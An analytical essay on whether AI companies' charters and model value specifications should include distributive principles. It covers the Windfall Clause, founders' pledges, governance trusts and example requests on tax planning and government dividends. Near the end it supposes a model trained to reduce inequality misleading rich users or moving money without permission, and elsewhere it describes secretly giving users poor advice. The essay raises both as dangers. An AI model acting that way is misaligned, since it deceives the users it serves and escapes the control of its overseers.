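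The company's value specification, the Model Spec, is a separate document, and its current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec rests on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and take care over their work and the people it affects. None of these is a rule for distribution. Human agency comes closest, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

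An earlier version is more directly about power. In it, OpenAI (2025) said that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it would not allow anyone to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar", so OpenAI probably still holds these views.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit. It tells Anthropic's model Claude not to take part in "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to help with coups, and Anthropic wants its models to be as hard to recruit. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it is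 using fair methods, acting openly, and still accountable to courts, voters and the press. Anthropic also hopes that AI's economic benefits will be shared widely, but it gives Claude no rule about how.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is Google's AI Principles, which the company revised in February 2025. Google promises to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Overall benefits can be very large even if many people get none of them.

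| Document | Floor | Limit on inequality | Limit on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission statement, 2016–17 | None | An aim, with no figure | None |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Some benefit for everyone | None | No "undue" concentration |
| Altman's principles, 2026 | An excellent life for everyone | None | Resistance to control by a few |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | None | None | Human control and civic participation |
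| Claude's constitution | None | None | Refusal to help with illegitimate concentration |
| Google's AI Principles | None | None | None |

*Claude's Constitution*, the strongest entry in the last column, covers Anthropic's general-access models, but Anthropic acknowledges that some models it builds for specialized uses don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US military therefore falls outside the rule. If so, the rule doesn't apply where it is most needed, because soldiers' refusals have stopped coups more often than anyone else's.

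### The Windfall Clause

None of these promises includes a number. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that an AI company sign a binding contract to give away a specified share of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. The proposal includes an illustrative scale of rates, each of which applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax.

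Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level, and one company makes a profit of $6 trillion, or 5% of that output.

| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $4,800 billion | $960 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

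The company would pay about $971 billion, or 16% of its profit. That is about $120 for each person on Earth, and more than four times what rich countries give in official development aid. A company with a profit of $100 billion would pay nothing.

The payments could support a real floor if one company came to dominate a much larger economy. If world output rose tenfold and the company's profit were a fifth of it, the payment would be about $82 trillion a year, or $10,000 a person, and the owners would keep $158 trillion. The clause is therefore a way to pay for a floor, but it sets no ceiling on what the owners keep, and the people who sign it stay in control of the company.

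Its main attraction is that companies can sign before anyone knows which of them will make such profits. A company that thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making them gives up very little by signing, and may gain goodwill from employees, governments and the public. Signing now resembles a choice behind the veil of ignorance, because each company's leaders can agree to share knowing that they may be among those who receive.

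Critics doubt that the winner would pay. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, John Bridge argued that the clause has a "remedies problem", because the remedies a court could order after a breach might not make such a company comply. A company with a twentieth of the world's income could afford decades of litigation, and a government that relied on its systems might not want to force it to comply.

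Defining a windfall by each company's profits also causes problems. A company that spends everything it earns on computing power may report no profit for years while it grows more powerful. The total owed also depends on how many companies share the gains. One company with profits of 10% of world output would owe about $2.2 trillion. A hundred companies with profits of 0.1% each would earn the same total and owe nothing, even if the same few people owned all of them. A scale based on the whole industry's profits would avoid this, but each company would then owe more when its rivals earned more.

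No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause, though OpenAI once had something stronger. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond investors' caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of them.

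Whether the nonprofit gets more under the old profit caps or from its shares depends on how much the company ends up being worth. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but gets $260 billion from its 26% of the shares. If the company is worth $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion under the caps but gets $5.2 trillion from its shares. It can also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the difference. Still, the change made the nonprofit better off in ordinary circumstances and probably much worse off after AGI, the case its mission is about.

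### Giving away money and keeping control

A pledge to give away wealth may not reduce the donor's power. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the founders' holding company has a single share that would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. The founders could donate the 80% without losing any of that vote, which would lapse only if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days.

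If a founder has $20 billion and gives away $16 billion, the ratio between that founder's wealth and anyone else's falls by four-fifths, but the founders' joint vote stays at 50.1%. Under a range limit on wealth, the donation would count as a large step towards equality, while a relational egalitarian who worried about control of the company would see almost no change. The gift also involves power, because a donor who chooses the recipients decides which diseases researchers study and which causes can hire staff.

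Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a check on the company's founders by electing a majority of its board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they don't profit when its value rises. But neither the public nor Anthropic's users choose the trustees, and amendments can change the trust's powers. The trust divides control among more people without making any of them accountable to the citizens whose income might one day depend on the company.

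A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and sales of new shares since then would have reduced the percentage. The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticized the restructuring, says the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them.

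It is doubtful that this makes the company share its gains. Before the restructuring closed, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that choosing the board does not guarantee that a nonprofit can stop decisions made for profit, and that OpenAI should write the priority of its charitable mission into the company's charter. The final agreement with Delaware's attorney general does this for safety and security questions, on which directors may consider only the mission. Dividing profits is not a safety question, so directors may also weigh shareholders' returns when they decide it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so in using the Foundation's power to remove company directors, they would largely be deciding whether to remove themselves.

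The Foundation's first large commitment was $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. This work may do great good, but it doesn't give anyone an income or a vote.

### Choosing principles when people disagree

A value specification raises a harder problem, because it sets rules for other people's projects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that developers shouldn't try to find the one true moral theory and train models to follow it. People hold very different moral beliefs, and those who reject the theory would have to live under it anyway. Gabriel argued that developers should instead look for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements.

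Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, which exists when people support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. A ban on helping anyone seize power by fraud or force would probably qualify. A sufficientarian wants it because a tyrant could abolish the floor, a relational egalitarian because nobody should be subject to a tyrant, and a follower of Nozick because tyrants take what belongs to others. A floor, unlike a limit on wealth, comes close to qualifying, but Nozick's followers object to taxing people to pay for it.

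Developers could instead ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or combine people's actual opinions by voting. In veil-of-ignorance experiments, students favoured an income floor with no limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, but the experiments left out what fortunes can buy. A vote would give different answers in Norway and Texas, so a developer would have to decide whether to train one model on the average or a different model for each place.

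Gabriel reaches a more demanding conclusion in a second essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's prospects, such as the courts, the economy and the welfare system. Gabriel argues that AI increasingly shapes how these institutions work, so egalitarian norms of justice apply to the AI they use. He says these systems must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst off.

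The two essays are compatible if the second applies to what a model does for institutions but not to everything it does for individuals. Rawls left people free to pursue their own aims within just institutions. An official who uses AI to allocate public housing would then have to consider the worst off, but a person using it to choose a holiday would not. G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Rawls, rejected this division because a society can have just laws and still be very unequal if its richest members bargain as hard as the law allows. AI makes his criticism more pressing because one model may advise millions of people at once. But no developer has a strong enough mandate to make a model refuse to help all users pursue their lawful self-interest.

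### A billionaire's tax plan

Suppose an American founder owns AI shares worth $50 billion that cost her almost nothing, and asks a model how to get $1 billion to spend with as little tax as possible. If she sells shares, federal tax takes up to 23.8% of the gain, so she has to sell about $1.31 billion worth and pay about $310 million in tax. She could legally borrow against the shares instead, and would pay interest but no tax on the loan. Her heirs may later be able to sell the shares without owing tax on the gain made during her life, although the estate tax may still apply.

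The model would have no clear answer under a specification that required it to protect a floor. Her $310 million comes to less than a dollar per American, and Congress might not have spent it on poor people anyway. The total matters more if the model gives everybody the same advice. A thousand such users would avoid $310 billion in tax, or about $900 per American, which is nearly what Sanders's wealth fund would pay each year. To act on the principle, the model would have to predict the combined effect of all its conversations and guess how Congress would use the money.

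A limit on inequality gives a clearer answer, but a bad one. With a limit of 20 to 1, the model would have to refuse anyone with more than twenty times the wealth of the poorest person. The poorest Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so this would exclude everybody with any savings. Any workable limit would need a figure that no legislature has chosen. The founder could hire an accountant instead, while people who can't afford one would lose the model's help if the developer set the limit too low. If the model instead gave the founder deliberately poor advice without telling her, it would be dishonest, and other users would have reason to wonder whether it was doing the same to them.

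A rule against helping anyone seize illegitimate power would allow the ordinary plan. It would stop the model from helping her set up shell companies to hide her purchase of a country's main news outlets, or write software that prevented the tax authority from auditing her. The distinction is sensible, but the rule misses the legal donations and friendships that worry Robeyns, because no single request for help with them would look like a seizure of power.

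Deference to fair political procedures also favours helping, because Congress wrote the rule about loans and can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, the model should explain the loan to the founder without a lecture and warn her about any part of her plan that a court might reject.

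Deference has to apply to people on both sides. If a senator's assistant asks how to close the loophole, the model should help just as well, including by explaining how billionaires would try to avoid the new law. Helping the founder more than the senator would be taking sides. Developers can test for this by giving models matched requests and comparing the quality of the answers.

### A government's AI dividend

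Suppose a finance ministry asks the model to design an AI dividend that costs 5% of national income. If income averages $90,000 a person, the ministry can pay everyone $4,500 a year. It could also pay $13,500 to the poorest third and nothing to the others, or buy shares and hand them out. The ministry hasn't said which it prefers, but any design the model drafts will favour one of these options.

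A floor principle is more useful here than in the founder's case. It directs the model to check first whether anyone would be left without enough, and to account for the fact that a payment fixed in dollars will lose value as prices rise. Since hardly anyone opposes a floor, a developer imposes little by making this the model's starting point. But a model guided only by this principle might recommend the cheapest way to bring everyone up to the floor and fail to mention that the recipients would own nothing.

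A model with a built-in limit on inequality might add a wealth cap that nobody requested, or argue for one so persistently that it amounts to lobbying. Voters may already have considered and rejected such a cap. A good adviser would still list a cap among the options, because the ministry should know that a dividend alone leaves the largest fortunes intact.

The bar on illegitimate power affects how the payment system should be designed, though it doesn't settle how large the payments should be. If the ministry asks for a hidden feature that lets the president delay payments to districts that vote against him, the model should refuse. It should also point out less sinister weaknesses, such as a rule that lets one official both declare an emergency and suspend all payments during it.

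Under the deferential approach, the model would show the ministry who gains and loses under each design and let the ministry choose. This seems right for a democracy. The right approach is less clear for a government that jails its opponents, because there is no fair procedure to defer to. Refusing all help would punish poor people for having a bad government. The model could help get the money to them while declining to build anything that made payments depend on loyalty. These two kinds of work may be hard to separate in practice, since any list of recipients also gives the government a list of people it could cut off.

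Together, the two requests support giving different principles different strengths. OpenAI's Model Spec already has a suitable structure. In the 2025 version, nobody using the model can override a "root" rule, but even an implicit instruction can override a "guideline". The ban on illegitimate power should be a root rule. Models should normally defer to lawful procedures. Attention to the floor fits best as a guideline for advice on public policy, which a government could override by stating another aim. The specification should not include a limit on inequality, but a model should be able to explain the arguments for one and help a legislature write it.

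### Authority and silence

The usual objection to putting any theory of justice in a specification is that developers lack the authority. A few hundred people at a private company would be deciding a question that philosophers and voters have argued about for centuries, and applying their answer in countries where none of them can vote. OpenAI makes a similar argument. It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because otherwise the company would be judging moral questions for everybody.

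The reply is that a specification without a distributive principle still affects distribution. Suppose a model helps every user cut their tax bill by 10%. Someone who owes $2,000 saves $200, and someone who owes $1 billion saves $100 million. Both get the same percentage cut, but the gap between them widens. When earlier models divided goods without instructions about fairness, they tended to maximize the total, which is a controversial principle. The developers' shareholders also gain if models' answers never challenge who owns the machines.

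The reply is correct about the effects, but it doesn't give developers the missing authority. A judge who applies an unjust tax law also affects who gets what, but most people still wouldn't want each judge to rewrite the tax code. If models help people within the law, a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law. But if developers train models to resist a kind of inequality, the legislature's decisions may no longer have the effects it intended.

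This answer works only while legislatures can act. In a country where a few owners already control the courts and the news, an instruction to "follow fair procedures" is empty, and a model that keeps helping the owners strengthens them. This is the main reason to make the bar on illegitimate power a root rule rather than rely entirely on deference. The bar protects the procedures that make deference worthwhile. Deference also doesn't help with distant stars or other resources that no existing government has a right to allocate. A model should avoid helping anyone make a permanent claim to these until some wider agreement exists.

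Developers can reduce the problem of authority without solving it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, invites criticism and collects views from the public. It argues that a model told only to be helpful and safe would make the hard choices itself, where people couldn't debate them. By the same argument, a developer should at least state what its models do by default when someone asks them to divide money, housing or computing power, so that people who disagree can object.

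### Why a charter can promise more

A company that gives away its own profits doesn't need anyone else to accept its theory of justice. A religious business may give a tenth of its income to the poor, and a cooperative may pay all its members the same, although most people would object to a law that required everyone to do the same. An AI company can therefore write a floor, equal shares or a limit on its founders' wealth into its charter, if its shareholders know this when they invest. But training a model to pursue the same aims would impose them on users who never agreed to them.

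Reliability is another reason to keep charters and value specifications apart. A charter can name a sum, a date and a court, but training is less exact. OpenAI warns that a model may learn the right behaviour for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. To achieve its goal, a model trained to reduce inequality might mislead a rich user or move money without permission. A developer who wants models to stay under human control has a strong reason not to give them a distributive goal of their own, even if the goal is just.

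Specifications also change often. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists revisions to the Model Spec in August and October. Frequent revision helps correct a model's conduct, but a promise of lifetime income should not depend on a document the company can rewrite every few months.

The separation is not perfect, because a commitment in a charter can affect a model through its specification. OpenAI says the Model Spec's opening statement of aims should help resolve ambiguities in the rules that follow, and the 2025 version of that statement mentions the mission of benefiting all of humanity. This influence seems harmless as long as it settles only borderline cases.

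If a company earned 5% of the world's income, its spending decisions would affect other people as much as most governments' budgets do, and owning the money would no longer settle who should decide how to spend it. At that size, the company should still be bound to pay, but public bodies should choose how to spend the payments. Its charter could provide for this by requiring the company to send the payments straight to citizens, or to a fund whose trustees citizens elect.

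A useful charter would therefore replace "the benefit of all" with a promise of a share of the company's value, rather than a share of its reported profit, which is easier to avoid paying. It would name the recipients and give them, or a public official acting for them, the right to sue. It would also treat voting power separately from money, for instance by ending founders' special voting rights once the company passes a certain size. Companies can make such commitments most easily before they sell shares to the public, because investors can then factor them into the price they pay. Adding them later means persuading shareholders who bought their shares without expecting them.
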